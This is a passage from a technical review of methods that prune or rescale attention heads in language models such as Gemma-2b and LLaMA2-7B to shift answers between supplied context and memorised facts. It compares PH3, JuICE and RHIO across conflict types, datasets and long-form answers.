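| Company Headquarter | 0.7 | 22.4 | 60.0 | 1.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Company Founder | 2.7 | 10.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
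| Book Author | 7.7 | 4.8 | 75.5 | 47.0 | 92.0 | 91.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that PH3's transfer is largely limited to closely related datasets, and say that heads found on capitals work for official languages but not for company headquarters. This matches the results for Gemma-2b quite well, but not those for LLaMA2-7B, where PH3 raised accuracy on headquarters from 1.1 to 74.0 per cent. That is almost the same as the 75.2 per cent the model scores when the prompt contains no false statement. Averaged over the six relations, PH3 and JuICE are half a point apart on this model. PH3 did much worse on headquarters when a whole paragraph supported the false answer. For one-sentence conflicts, whether heads chosen on capitals also work for companies and books seems to depend on the model.

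One should be careful about reading these numbers as support for context faithfulness. PH3 favours memory by removing heads that help copy the supplied answer, and copying may work much the same way for a city and an author. It favours context by removing heads that help recall the stored answer, and those heads could well be more specific to a subject. That would explain Yu and colleagues' failure on CounterFact. PH3's own results don't settle this, because it transferred better to Country when favouring context.

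Li and colleagues also tested transfer for interventions that push models towards the context. They chose heads on Proverb Ending, a task in which the model must finish a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word. The other datasets included NQ-Swap, which takes Natural Questions and replaces the answer in the passage with another name. Gains on these two datasets are easy to compare because both start from about the same accuracy, 25.9 per cent for Proverb Ending and 27.2 per cent for NQ-Swap on average over Gemma-2b, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Calculated from the reported scores, the gains on Proverb Ending and NQ-Swap were 32.5 and 14.3 points for PH3 with 200 selection examples, and 49.8 and 20.5 points for JuICE.

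Both methods therefore kept less than half of their gain on NQ-Swap, and starting rates can't explain the difference. NQ-Swap may be harder, since the model has to find the answer in a passage. Gains also shrank on the other three datasets, averaging 9.0 points for PH3 and 19.0 for JuICE. Still, neither method made any of the three models worse on any of the four new datasets, a better result than Yu and colleagues got with a single head on CounterFact. JuICE tunes its scaling factors on validation data, so these may have differed between datasets even with a fixed list of heads.

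### The same heads with other wordings

Two reproductions of the work by Ortu and colleagues give more detail on wording. Both steer GPT-2 towards the memory answer by increasing the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer, which these heads then suppress.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* wrote each of a prompt's two sentences in one of three patterns, such as "Consider" followed by the subject and a new sentence beginning with "It", which gave nine combinations. The edit produced more memory answers in all nine, so the heads weren't tied to one sentence form. The best factor was 10 when both sentences had the same pattern and 5 when they differed. With the "Consider" pattern first and the original pattern second, a factor of 5 gave 7,651 memory answers out of 10,000 and a factor of 10 gave 5,427, so keeping the factor at 10 would have lowered the rate by 22 percentage points.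 Random heads from the same layers had almost no effect at factors up to 10, so the gains came from these particular heads.

A larger change of format gave a less favourable result. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question and used the same heads with a factor of 5. The reported share of memory answers rose from 49.8 to 94.0 per cent, but this share counts only memory and context answers. Across all 4,329 prompts, memory answers rose from 2,158 to 2,751, or 63.5 per cent, while context answers fell from 2,171 to 175. The other 1,403 outputs, almost a third, were neither. The edited model rarely copied the false answer from the context, but it often failed to give the true one.

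The same reproduction sorted Ortu and colleagues' prompts by subject. After the edit, memory answers outnumbered context answers in only three categories (vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms). The first two make up more than half of the data and consist mostly of questions about which company makes a product. The product's name often begins with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that, with a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the memory answer in 71 per cent of cases when the subject's name contained it and in 23 per cent when it didn't. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from another part of the prompt, and such copying can't transfer to facts whose subject doesn't contain the answer.

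### How far the selected heads overlap

A list of heads can fail on new facts because the heads have a weaker effect there or because some have the opposite effect. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found examples of both by computing each head's contribution separately for different categories of answer. In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength across categories, but each kept favouring the same answer, either context or memory. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the context answer when the answer was a location and the memory answer when it was a language. Its contribution averaged only 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, so a search that ranks heads by their average would miss it. At least in GPT-2, the heads' contributions depended much more on the category of the answer than on the category of the subject.

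If the selection set contained only capitals, a head like this would look like a context head, so PH3 would not prune it, and it would then favour memory on questions about languages. PH3's results for Pythia-6.9B fit this pattern. Context answers rose by between 34 and 38 points on World Capital, Country and Continent, whose answers are all places, but by only 20 points on Official Language, although the starting rates were similar. This evidence is at most suggestive, because Pythia-12B doesn't show the same pattern and nobody has tested whether head 24.5 is responsible.

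Neither Yu and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report how many of the same heads a search on another relation would find. The closest figures come from a different kind of conflict, in which some of the worked examples in a prompt contradict the others. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-4B on two tasks, inferring what an operator does and inferring the meaning of an invented word. The tasks shared ten of their top twenty late-layer heads involved in resolving the conflict, and four of their top twenty heads whose attention is sensitive to the conflicting evidence. Both overlaps are far above chance, since two random lists of twenty from the model's more than one thousand heads would share less than one on average. Pruning the top ten late-layer heads found on the invented words also improved performance on the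 operator task, but only by 3.8 per cent on average across models.

How much the heads overlap across datasets also depends on what they do. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separated heads that recognise which task the examples show from heads that learn the task's mapping from input to label. The task-recognition heads and the heads that continue repeated patterns were largely the same across datasets, but the task-learning heads varied a lot. Pruning the top 3 per cent of task-recognition heads, chosen on a single sentiment dataset, reduced the accuracy of three Llama models to near zero on three of six other datasets. The effect was weaker on two others and in the Qwen models. The heads that transferred best here were ones the models needed, so pruning heads that are shared across datasets won't necessarily help.

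## Transfer to other kinds of conflict

Most of the transfer tests so far changed the fact or the wording and kept the false text to a single sentence. In real use, the contradiction may come from a persuasive article, two search results that disagree, or a correct update to something the model learned years ago. Heads chosen using single false sentences may not help with any of these conflicts, and in one model some of these heads had the opposite effect.

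### The conflicts that researchers have used

A substitution conflict swaps one name in a short text. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt places Amazon's headquarters in Tokyo, then repeats the sentence up to the city name. A coherent conflict uses a whole paragraph. In their Amazon example, the paragraph adds that Tokyo is where "key decisions are made", and is followed by a question about the headquarters. NQ-Swap falls between the two because it swaps a name inside a real passage.

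Memo-Trap, a collection of four tasks, uses an instruction instead of a false fact to create the conflict. One prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in "early", followed by the opening words "Better late than". The memorised saying ends in "never".

Two texts in the prompt can also contradict each other. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with a country's true capital and another with a false one. Some conflicts arise naturally, either because a fact changes, such as the World Cup winner, or because people dispute it.

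| Kind of conflict | Example | Pruning or scaling of heads in the studies covered here |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution in a sentence | Amazon's headquarters are in Tokyo | Towards context and towards memory |
| Substitution in a real passage | NQ-Swap | Towards context |
| Written paragraph or document | A paragraph about Amazon's life in Tokyo | Towards memory; towards context only on World Capital D |
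| Instruction against a familiar phrase | Memo-Trap | Towards context |
| Two supplied texts | One names Paris, the other Rome | None with factual texts |
| Outdated or disputed fact | Last World Cup's winner | None with supplied text |

Li and colleagues overlook World Capital D, the document version of the capitals data that Jin and colleagues tested, when they write that earlier head interventions used only substitution conflicts. But the two groups' written conflicts are very different. LLaMA2-7B gave the memory answer to 95.5 per cent of the World Capital D questions and to none of the capital questions with Li and colleagues' paragraphs. The model can recall these facts, since it scored 95.1 per cent in Li and colleagues' test without false text, and a GPT model wrote the text in both cases.

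Jin and colleagues don't print any of their documents, so the cause is hard to establish. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues' paragraphs are very easy to copy from. The one about France opens with "The capital city of France is Beijing", mentions Beijing twice more, and ends with a question and the words "The capital city of France is", so a model only has to repeat the opening sentence.

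Fouilhé and colleagues tested the same kind of paragraph on 31 models. It raised the share of context answers in every model, by a median of 19 points over a single false sentence. They also put about 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B this raised context answers from 29 to 93 per cent, so in that model the length of the text may matter more than its support for the false answer. The effect was inconsistent in other model families, and the rate fell by 38.8 points in the 3B base version of Ministral-3. "Coherent conflict" therefore combines length, repetition and supporting content, and the effect of a head intervention may depend on any of them.

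### Heads that help with a sentence and hurt with a paragraph

Li and colleagues removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They used capitals that the model had learned. The table lists the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context answer under substitution.

| Head removed | Context answer: sentence | Context answer: paragraph | Memory answer: sentence | Memory answer: paragraph |
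|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

(Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although removing them from the sentence prompts favoured the context answer, as removing a memory head would. The effect of removal is clearer than the label.)

Someone who chose heads using single sentences would remove all four to make Gemma-2b follow the text. But when the text is a paragraph, removing head 9.3 or 13.5 would make the model follow it less. This damage would be easy to miss, because the model already follows such paragraphs almost every time and nobody would expect to need the intervention there. Something similar may explain why Pythia-12B gave fewer context answers on World Capital D after PH3 pruning, but nobody has checked those heads.

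It is less clear how much the reversal means. The four heads were the top of a ranking, so some shrinkage on new prompts is expected, but shrinkage alone wouldn't produce a drop of 0.17. Part of the drop could be a ceiling effect, because if the context answer is already nearly certain, almost any disturbance will lower it, including the removal of a head with no particular role in the conflict. Results for larger components are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues removed whole attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, nearly every removal lowered the memory answer when there was no false text and raised it when there was a false paragraph. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block, out of 26 layers, raised it in all three conditions.

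Still, when Li and colleagues removed head 9.3 on the paragraph prompts, about half of the probability lost by the context answer went to the memory answer. That suggests the head was helping to copy the false name. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would help to separate this from general damage, but they report results for only the four heads.

The reversal also makes it easy to miss a weakness in the sentence results: removing heads 8.0, 15.6 and 13.5 did little to weaken the memorised answer. Removing 8.0 added 0.18 to the probability of the context answer but took only 0.03 from that of the memorised answer, so most of the gain came from other tokens. The same is true of the other two heads.

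### Why useful changes need not add up

The ranking also does little to predict the effect of removing several heads together. In the coherent-conflict test described earlier, removing the ten best heads gave the memory answer a lower probability than removing only the best three (0.14 against 0.24), even though each of the ten had helped when removed alone. Li and colleagues ranked the heads on a small part of the data and measured these probabilities on the rest.

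The last seven removals didn't help, which suggests that the heads don't work independently. Heads in later layers use the output of heads in earlier layers, so removing an early head changes the hidden state that a later head receives. The later head may then behave differently than it did during the ranking.

Li and colleagues show how this can happen in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. The second head can use the mark to find the false answer and copy it, or it can find the subject and write the stored fact. The same weights do both jobs. Suppose the second head gives the copying cue a score of $C_1$ and the subject a score of $C_2$, and writes the two answers with strengths $C_3$ and $C_4$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the memory answer wins when

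$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3.$$

Now suppose the model copies its answer from the context instead of recalling it. Both heads are necessary for copying, which makes both candidates for removal. Removing only the first eliminates the copying cue, so the second head writes the stored fact instead, but removing both leaves no head that can write that fact.

This proof covers a very small model with idealised embeddings. It shows that helpful removals can cancel each other out, which is a plausible reason for the drop from 0.24 to 0.14, but Li and colleagues didn't trace the ten heads in Gemma-2b to check whether this happened there.

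### JuICE step by step

JuICE ("Just Run Twice") addresses the sign reversal through how it selects heads, and the cancellation through how it changes them. The procedure for the tests towards memory is as follows.

1. Take four selection examples about capitals and write each in three forms: with no false text, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph.
2. Scale each head's output up and down by several factors, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes. Add up the changes separately for each form and for each direction of scaling.
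3. Discard a head from the "scale up" list if its total is negative for any of the three forms, and do the same for the "scale down" list.
4. Add the remaining totals across the forms and keep the top $K$ heads on each list. Li and colleagues set $K$ to 5 for their smaller models and 10 for their larger ones.
5. Run the model on the new prompt without changing it, and store the outputs of the chosen heads.
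6. Run it again on the same prompt. This time, add a scaled copy of each stored output to the head's current output.

With $h^{(1)}$ for a head's stored output and $h^{(2)}$ for what the head computes in the second run, the new output is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h^{(2)} + \beta\, h^{(1)},$$

where $\beta$ is positive for heads on the first list and negative for heads on the second. Li and colleagues chose the two values on validation data, from 0 to 5 and from 0 to −3. Four examples are thus enough to pick the heads, but they aren't all the labelled data that the method uses.

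In the earliest layer that JuICE changes, the second run has not yet altered anything, so $h^{(2)} = h^{(1)}$ and the formula reduces to ordinary scaling with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$. Setting $\beta = -1$ there is the same as pruning. JuICE differs from scaling only in later layers. In the toy model, with $\beta = -1$ for both heads, the first head's output cancels to zero and the second head switches to recalling the stored fact. JuICE keeps that new output and subtracts the old one, which had copied the false answer, whereas pruning would also have deleted the new output.

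### Results towards memory

Li and colleagues compared JuICE with JuNe ("Just Run Once") and with PH3, which they ran with 200 selection examples and with four. JuNe chooses heads the same way as JuICE but scales them in a single run. The table below averages their results for six models: Gemma-2b, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, OLMo-7B, Phi-2 and StableLM2-1.6B. The first two columns cover six relations, with the true answer as the target.

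| Method | Towards memory, false sentence (%) | Towards memory, false paragraph (%) | Towards context, five datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.5 | 0.4 | 41.7 |
| PH3, 4 examples | 57.4 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| PH3, 200 examples | 63.1 | 40.3 | 52.7 |
| JuNe (one run) | 66.1 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| JuICE (two runs) | 74.1 | 70.2 | 59.7 |

JuICE lost only 4 points going from a sentence to a paragraph, while PH3 with 200 examples lost 23. The single-run version of JuICE lost 7, so much of the robustness did not depend on the second run, which added about 8 points on sentences and 11 on paragraphs.

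The rest of the difference may not come only from the rule that a head must help in every form of conflict. JuNe can also amplify heads as well as suppress them, and it usually changes fewer heads than PH3 (at most 20 in LLaMA2-7B, where PH3 may prune over a hundred). Li and colleagues don't report a version of JuICE with heads chosen on false sentences alone, which would isolate the effect of the rule.

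The overall average also hides where PH3 fails. Both methods selected their heads using the capitals relation, and their results, averaged over the same six models, vary widely by relation.

| Relation | PH3 (200), sentence | PH3 (200), paragraph | JuICE, sentence | JuICE, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 86.0 | 74.6 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Official Language | 88.5 | 71.8 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
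| Athlete Sport | 68.5 | 23.7 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Book Author | 59.3 | 27.8 | 78.6 | 73.1 |
| Company Headquarter | 43.3 | 22.9 | 57.8 | 50.9 |
| Company Founder | 33.0 | 21.0 | 42.5 | 40.6 |

PH3's drop on capitals comes entirely from Phi-2, where its accuracy on paragraphs was zero for every relation. In the other five models, its average rose slightly on capitals, from 87.9 to 89.5 per cent, but fell on sports from 79.3 to 28.4. So PH3 worked much better when only the kind of conflict or only the kind of fact was new than when both were. A test that varies only one of them would have missed this. The clearest case is LLaMA2-7B on company headquarters, where PH3 matched JuICE with a false sentence but scored 12.1 per cent to JuICE's 73.6 with a false paragraph.

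These results also mean that we can't simply assume the sign reversal explains PH3's failures on paragraphs. Li and colleagues found the reversal on capitals in Gemma-2b, the same task and model on which PH3 did better with paragraphs than with sentences (88.1 against 64.3 per cent). The two findings are compatible, because PH3 was used to push towards memory and ranked the heads differently, while removing the four reversed heads pushes towards context on sentences.

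### Whether any kind of conflict was new to JuICE

JuICE's tests of steering towards memory use the same three forms of prompt as its selection step. Five of the six datasets test relations not used in selection, so the results are good evidence that the heads transfer to other facts. They are much weaker evidence that the heads transfer to other kinds of conflict, because the selection step had already rejected every head that did badly on a false paragraph. A stricter test would select the heads and set the scaling factors using only clean prompts and false sentences, then evaluate them on false paragraphs. The sign reversal is a reason to expect some loss of performance in that test.

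The comparison with PH3 may be uneven for the same reason. The original PH3 uses only one-sentence conflicts to find heads to prune in favour of memory, and Li and colleagues don't explain whether they also scored its heads on paragraphs. If they didn't, the paragraph conflicts in the test were new to PH3 but not to JuICE.

They did change the wording within each kind of conflict, replacing the standard templates with random ones such as "According to the textbook, the capital city of" and keeping the same intervention procedure. JuICE's average on false sentences fell from 75.3 to 64.5 per cent in Gemma-2b and from 84.2 to 70.8 in LLaMA3-8B. On paragraphs it fell by 3 points in Gemma-2b and 14 in LLaMA3-8B. But the unmodified models scored below 3 per cent on the same prompts, so JuICE's gains don't depend on one exact template.

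### Results towards context

The tests that matter most for context faithfulness come closer to using a kind of conflict that played no part in choosing the heads. Li and colleagues chose the heads on Proverb Ending, the Memo-Trap task with familiar sayings, and tested them on the other three Memo-Trap tasks and on NQ-Swap. Memo-Trap sets an instruction against a memorised phrase, while NQ-Swap puts a false name in a passage and asks a factual question. Li and colleagues don't describe several forms of conflict in the Proverb Ending selection set, so their rule that a head must help in every form may have been applied to only one.

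As the previous section described, the gains on NQ-Swap in Gemma-2b and the two Llama models were less than half of those on Proverb Ending. The gains transferred less well in the other three models. JuICE raised their accuracy by an average of 27 points on Proverb Ending but only 6 on NQ-Swap. In StableLM2-1.6B, it gained 31.7 points on Proverb Ending and 2.6 on NQ-Swap. PH3 with 200 examples added an average of 4 points on NQ-Swap across these three models, though it slightly lowered accuracy in Phi-2.

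Contrastive decoding, which picks tokens by comparing the model's predictions with and without the supplied text, reached between 37.0 and 41.1 per cent on NQ-Swap in the same three models, while JuICE reached between 13.0 and 30.1 per cent. The models could therefore have followed the passages more often than they did with JuICE, so the small gains seem to be due at least partly to poor transfer from sayings to passages.

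The second run mattered more in this direction. In Gemma-2b, scaling the heads in one run left the Proverb Ending score almost unchanged at 26.8 per cent, even though the heads were chosen on that dataset. With two runs, the score reached 74.6 per cent. Averaged over all six models and five datasets, the single-run version did slightly worse than PH3 with 200 examples, while JuICE did 7 points better.

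### Two texts that disagree, and facts that change

When a prompt contained two contradictory sentences about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6 per cent of the time. The false sentence came directly before the question, so the model wasn't copying whatever came last. Jin and colleagues then blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the model was copying the true answer from the true sentence and no longer recalling it from the country's name.

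In this setting, pruning heads that recall stored facts might achieve little if the model can get the same answer from the text, and pruning heads that copy would affect both sentences. Context faithfulness isn't well defined here, because both answers come from the context. Jin and colleagues traced attention in this setting but didn't prune any heads. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports the nearest pruning test, which used contradictory worked examples and found the average improvement of 3.8 per cent mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues leave disagreements between supplied texts to future work.

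The closest evidence on changing or disputed facts comes from contradictions inside a model's own memory. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on short biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on details such as their university. They repeated the experiment with DynamicQA, a dataset that includes changing and disputed facts. Their interventions included pruning and JuICE, and changing selected heads worked better than changing whole layers. All the interventions were markedly less effective on DynamicQA, where heads that specialised in one of the two competing facts were also much rarer.

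In one test they replaced the output of a single attention layer with the output from a copy of the model that had never seen the contradictions. With the best layer for each dataset, this switched Qwen3-4B's answer in 58.6 per cent of cases for the invented people and 27.4 per cent for DynamicQA. The layer that was best for the invented people switched only 14.6 per cent of answers on DynamicQA. Choosing the layer on artificial facts therefore lost about half of the effect that the best layer had on realistic ones.

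Two details make the gap hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues scored the first token for the invented people and the full name for DynamicQA, which is a stricter test. They also created the DynamicQA contradictions by inserting replacement answers into the texts before training, so those conflicts aren't entirely natural either. The prompt also contained no false document. In real use, an outdated fact may involve conflict both within the training data and between training and the prompt, since the model may have seen the old and new answers in training and then receive a document with the new one.

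### Why gains from different conflicts are hard to compare

How strongly a model holds on to its memory also depends on things that the labels "substitution" and "coherent" don't cover. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations:

- In the first regime, the model sees one document and a question. How convincing the document is should matter most.
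- In the second, the model's own answer is also in play, usually because it gave that answer earlier in the conversation. How well it knows the fact should matter most.
- In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and that instruction should dominate.

He tested this by prompting alone, without changing any heads. The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, and every condition used the same one-sentence false statement. The two conditions with instructions used 100 of the 450 questions.

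| Model | One document: followed it (%) | After giving its own answer (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

DeepSeek's drop in the second column overstates how often it went back to answering from memory, because 25.5 per cent of its outputs there supported neither answer. After Llama had committed to an answer, it switched to the false one for 84.6 per cent of the most obscure subjects, compared with 53.8 per cent of the most famous.

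For most of these models, a head intervention could improve the score by almost nothing in the first column, but by a good deal in the second. Two papers could therefore report very different gains from the same heads on the same facts. This already affects the results above. The prompts of Yu and colleagues and the basic prompts of Jin and colleagues belong to the first regime. Memo-Trap's tasks include instructions on what to write, so they fit the third better. JuICE's average score for steering towards context combines results from Memo-Trap and NQ-Swap. Nobody has tested head interventions on a model that has already committed to its own answer.

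The evidence for the framework's first regime is weaker than for the other two. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary how convincing the document was. He relied instead on two earlier studies. In Longpre and colleagues' study, models ignored passages with swapped names about 47 per cent of the time, and in Xie and colleagues' study, models followed fluent false passages about 96 per cent of the time. He calls this a gap of 49 points, but that figure is the rate of following passages in the second study minus the rate of ignoring them in the first. If all the remaining answers in the first study followed the passage, the gap is 43 points.

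The three regimes also don't predict some results. World Capital D gives the model one GPT-written document and no instruction, which should make the document easy to believe, yet LLaMA2-7B almost always answered from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues got a 95-point swing from Qwen3-14B just by rewording the question, entirely within the first regime.

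## Effects on long answers and long documents

Explaining a contract takes several sentences, and each may depend on a different clause. The tests described so far from the main pruning and scaling papers score only a name, a short reference answer or the end of a phrase. The evidence on longer outputs comes from related methods, most of which change where heads attend.

In the Poland prompt, an edit succeeds if it puts London's logit above Warsaw's at one position. When the model writes a paragraph, the same edit acts at every token, and few of those tokens involve a choice between the text and memory. The model also has to finish clauses, keep pronouns consistent and connect one fact to the next. A head that promotes "Warsaw" in the Poland prompt may do something useful at those other positions, and pruning the head would remove that function too.

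Mistakes also carry forward, because the model reads its own output as it continues. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a route-finding task. The prompt lists cities, each with one outgoing connection, and the model has to write out the route from Herne to Leatherhead. It got the first three steps right, then went from Thornton to Bordon instead of Leatherhead and never reached its destination. A model that got each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently, would complete 66 per cent of four-step routes but only 12 per cent of twenty-step routes. A loss of accuracy that looks small in a one-word test could therefore make most long answers wrong.

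An answer can take its details from a document and still be unfaithful to it. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, asked GPT-4o-mini how Russian Blue cats differ from British Blues. One of the supplied documents describes yellow eyes and white patches as flaws in Russian Blues, but the model attributed them to British Blues. Stronger copying wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of error.

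### How researchers score a paragraph

A paragraph has no single correct wording, so the matching rules for short answers don't work. Huang and colleagues instead split each response into sentences and give each one to MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a set of documents supports a statement. This relation is called entailment. With $e(s_i, D) = 1$ if the documents $D$ support sentence $s_i$ and 0 if they don't, a response of $n$ sentences scores

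$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(s_i, D).$$

The average is more lenient than their own definition, which counts a whole response as unfaithful if a single sentence is unsupported. If each sentence independently had a 90 per cent chance of being supported, 73 per cent of three-sentence answers would be fully supported, but only 35 per cent of ten-sentence answers.

A sentence can also contain several claims, such as who founded a company, when and where. Claim-level scoring checks each one separately, so one wrong date doesn't cancel two correct facts. Huang and colleagues instead use claims to measure how much of a good answer the model included. For one dataset, GPT-3.5 breaks the human-written answer into claims, and the score, called claim recall, is the share of those claims that the model's response supports. A response that makes only a few safe statements can score well on faithfulness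 but badly on recall.

Researchers can also use a general-purpose model to grade the whole answer, including its clarity and relevance. However, the model's knowledge from training may lead it to accept a true statement that the documents don't support. Human raters are slower but can make finer distinctions. Huang and colleagues had two people mark statements as fully, partly or not supported, and rate how completely each answer used the relevant information.

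All the faithfulness scores reward copying. A sentence copied from a document counts as supported, whether or not it helps answer the question. In the cat example, a list of facts about Russian Blues could score 100 per cent without naming a single difference between the breeds. A report on long answers should therefore give claim recall and the share of text copied word for word as well as the faithfulness score.

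As with recall on short answers, a high score on true documents doesn't show whether the model used the text or its memory. None of the studies below ran the long-answer test with false or updated documents that would separate the two.

### Masking the heads that copy

Retrieval heads copy from the context. When the model writes a word that appears in the prompt, such a head attends strongly to the earlier occurrence. Huang and colleagues used a detection method by Wu and colleagues to find these heads in three Llama-2 chat models, then masked the highest-ranked ones in steps from 0 to 100. Masking has the same effect as pruning because it sets a head's attention weights to zero, which makes its output zero.

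One study tested models on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with paragraph-length answers. Each of the 300 questions came with one document that contains the answer and four others from Wikipedia. Faithfulness fell as more retrieval heads were masked, while masking 100 randomly chosen non-retrieval heads had little effect.

| Model | Nothing masked (%) | 100 retrieval heads masked (%) | 100 other heads masked (%) |
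|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

The 70B result is the most striking, because 100 heads are only about 2 per cent of that model's total, compared with about 10 per cent in the 7B model. The random control rules out the number of masked heads as the cause, but not the possibility that retrieval heads also matter for writing coherent text. An incoherent sentence would fail the entailment check too. Huang and colleagues suspect that masking 150 heads in the 7B model makes its answers less coherent.

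They also compared the errors by hand with 50 unfaithful answers from the unmodified 7B model. In both groups, the most common error was an answer that began with supported information and then added invented information. The second most common was complete fabrication. The similarity suggests that masking with 100 heads produces recognisable mistakes and not just noise.

This matters for PH3, which may remove about 50 heads from LLaMA2-7B. Its scoring method should keep heads that help to copy a false capital, but a head that is unimportant for copying one city from one sentence could still be necessary for finding the next fact in five documents. Jin and colleagues had no list of retrieval heads to compare with their own list because they published PH3 shortly before Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads.

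The masking results are evidence that a model needs these heads, but not that amplifying them would help. Amplifying a head that already copies the right words may add little, and it could make the model copy where it should draw a conclusion. Huang and colleagues didn't scale any head above its normal output.

### Training on the errors that masking produces

Instead, they used the masked models to generate examples of what to avoid. Their method, RHIO, works as follows:

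1. Mask the top 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B or 13B and generate unfaithful answers to 5,677 questions with supplied documents.
2. Collect faithful answers to the same questions from the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.
3. Train the original model on both sets, with a control token in front of each answer that marks it as faithful or unfaithful.
4. When answering a new question, compute the next token's logits once with each control token, and push them away from the unfaithful version.

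With $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the logits under the faithful and unfaithful tokens, the last step uses

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_+ - \alpha\, z_-, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the contrast between two predictions rather than scaling a head. RHIO masks no heads when the finished model answers questions, so its gains come from training and decoding.

Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on GroundBench, which they assembled from five datasets of questions with long answers, using only documents with enough information to answer them. With RHIO, average faithfulness was 82.4 per cent for the 7B model and 83.8 per cent for the 13B model, compared with 73.0 and 74.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone. Both gains are about 9.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 12.84 and 12.59 per cent. Training on the unfaithful answers accounts for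 7.1 points of the 7B model's gain and 6.0 points of the 13B model's, and the decoding step accounts for the rest.

The quality scores are less encouraging. They measure word overlap with a reference answer for most datasets, claim recall for ELI5-WebGPT, and a combination of fluency and the accuracy of quoted passages for QuoteSum. The table gives the 7B results, with ordinary fine-tuning first and RHIO second.

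| Dataset | Faithfulness (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | 82.5 → 90.3 | 37.4 → 38.7 |
| ExpertQA | 68.1 → 75.5 | 42.5 → 39.3 |
| HAGRID | 78.1 → 86.4 | 50.9 → 49.6 |
| ELI5-WebGPT | 73.3 → 82.5 | 47.9 → 42.1 |
| QuoteSum | 62.9 → 77.0 | 40.8 → 42.8 |

Quality fell on three of the five datasets, and the 13B model shows the same pattern. One of the two increases is on QuoteSum, which rewards quotation. More copying would explain that increase, although Huang and colleagues didn't measure copying. Their printed RHIO answer to the cat question begins with a sentence about only the Russian Blue, almost identical to one in the second document.

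The human ratings are better evidence that the gain is real. Raters judged 87.5 per cent of the 13B RHIO model's statements fully supported, up from 76.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Completeness, meaning coverage of the relevant information in the documents, rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, though copying could also raise this score. GPT-4o scored 86.5 per cent for support and 4.2 for completeness. The raters saw 200 answers from four systems, far too few for RHIO's one-point lead over GPT-4o in support to be reliable.

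When Huang and colleagues used RHIO to train on unfaithful examples made by swapping names or relations, as in a substitution conflict, faithfulness improved only marginally. Errors produced by masking the model's own heads worked better than errors from the other Llama-2 model. Long-form unfaithfulness probably involves much more than putting the wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Strengthening attention while the model writes

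Two methods try to amplify the use of relevant text at run time. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) began with a test in which they told the model which text was relevant. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct twenty documents, one of which contained the answer, and ranked its 672 heads by how much they attended to that document while the model responded. They call the top heads contextual heads. Only five of the top twenty are also among the top twenty retrieval heads.

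For each chosen head, the intervention raised the share of attention on the relevant document from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ below 1, and reduced the other weights so that the total remained one. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85. Applying the intervention to the top twenty heads raised exact-match accuracy from about 59 to 91.6 per cent. The unmodified model scored 84.7 per cent when it received only the relevant document. Changing a few random heads hardly raised accuracy, and changing 600 heads lowered it below its starting level.

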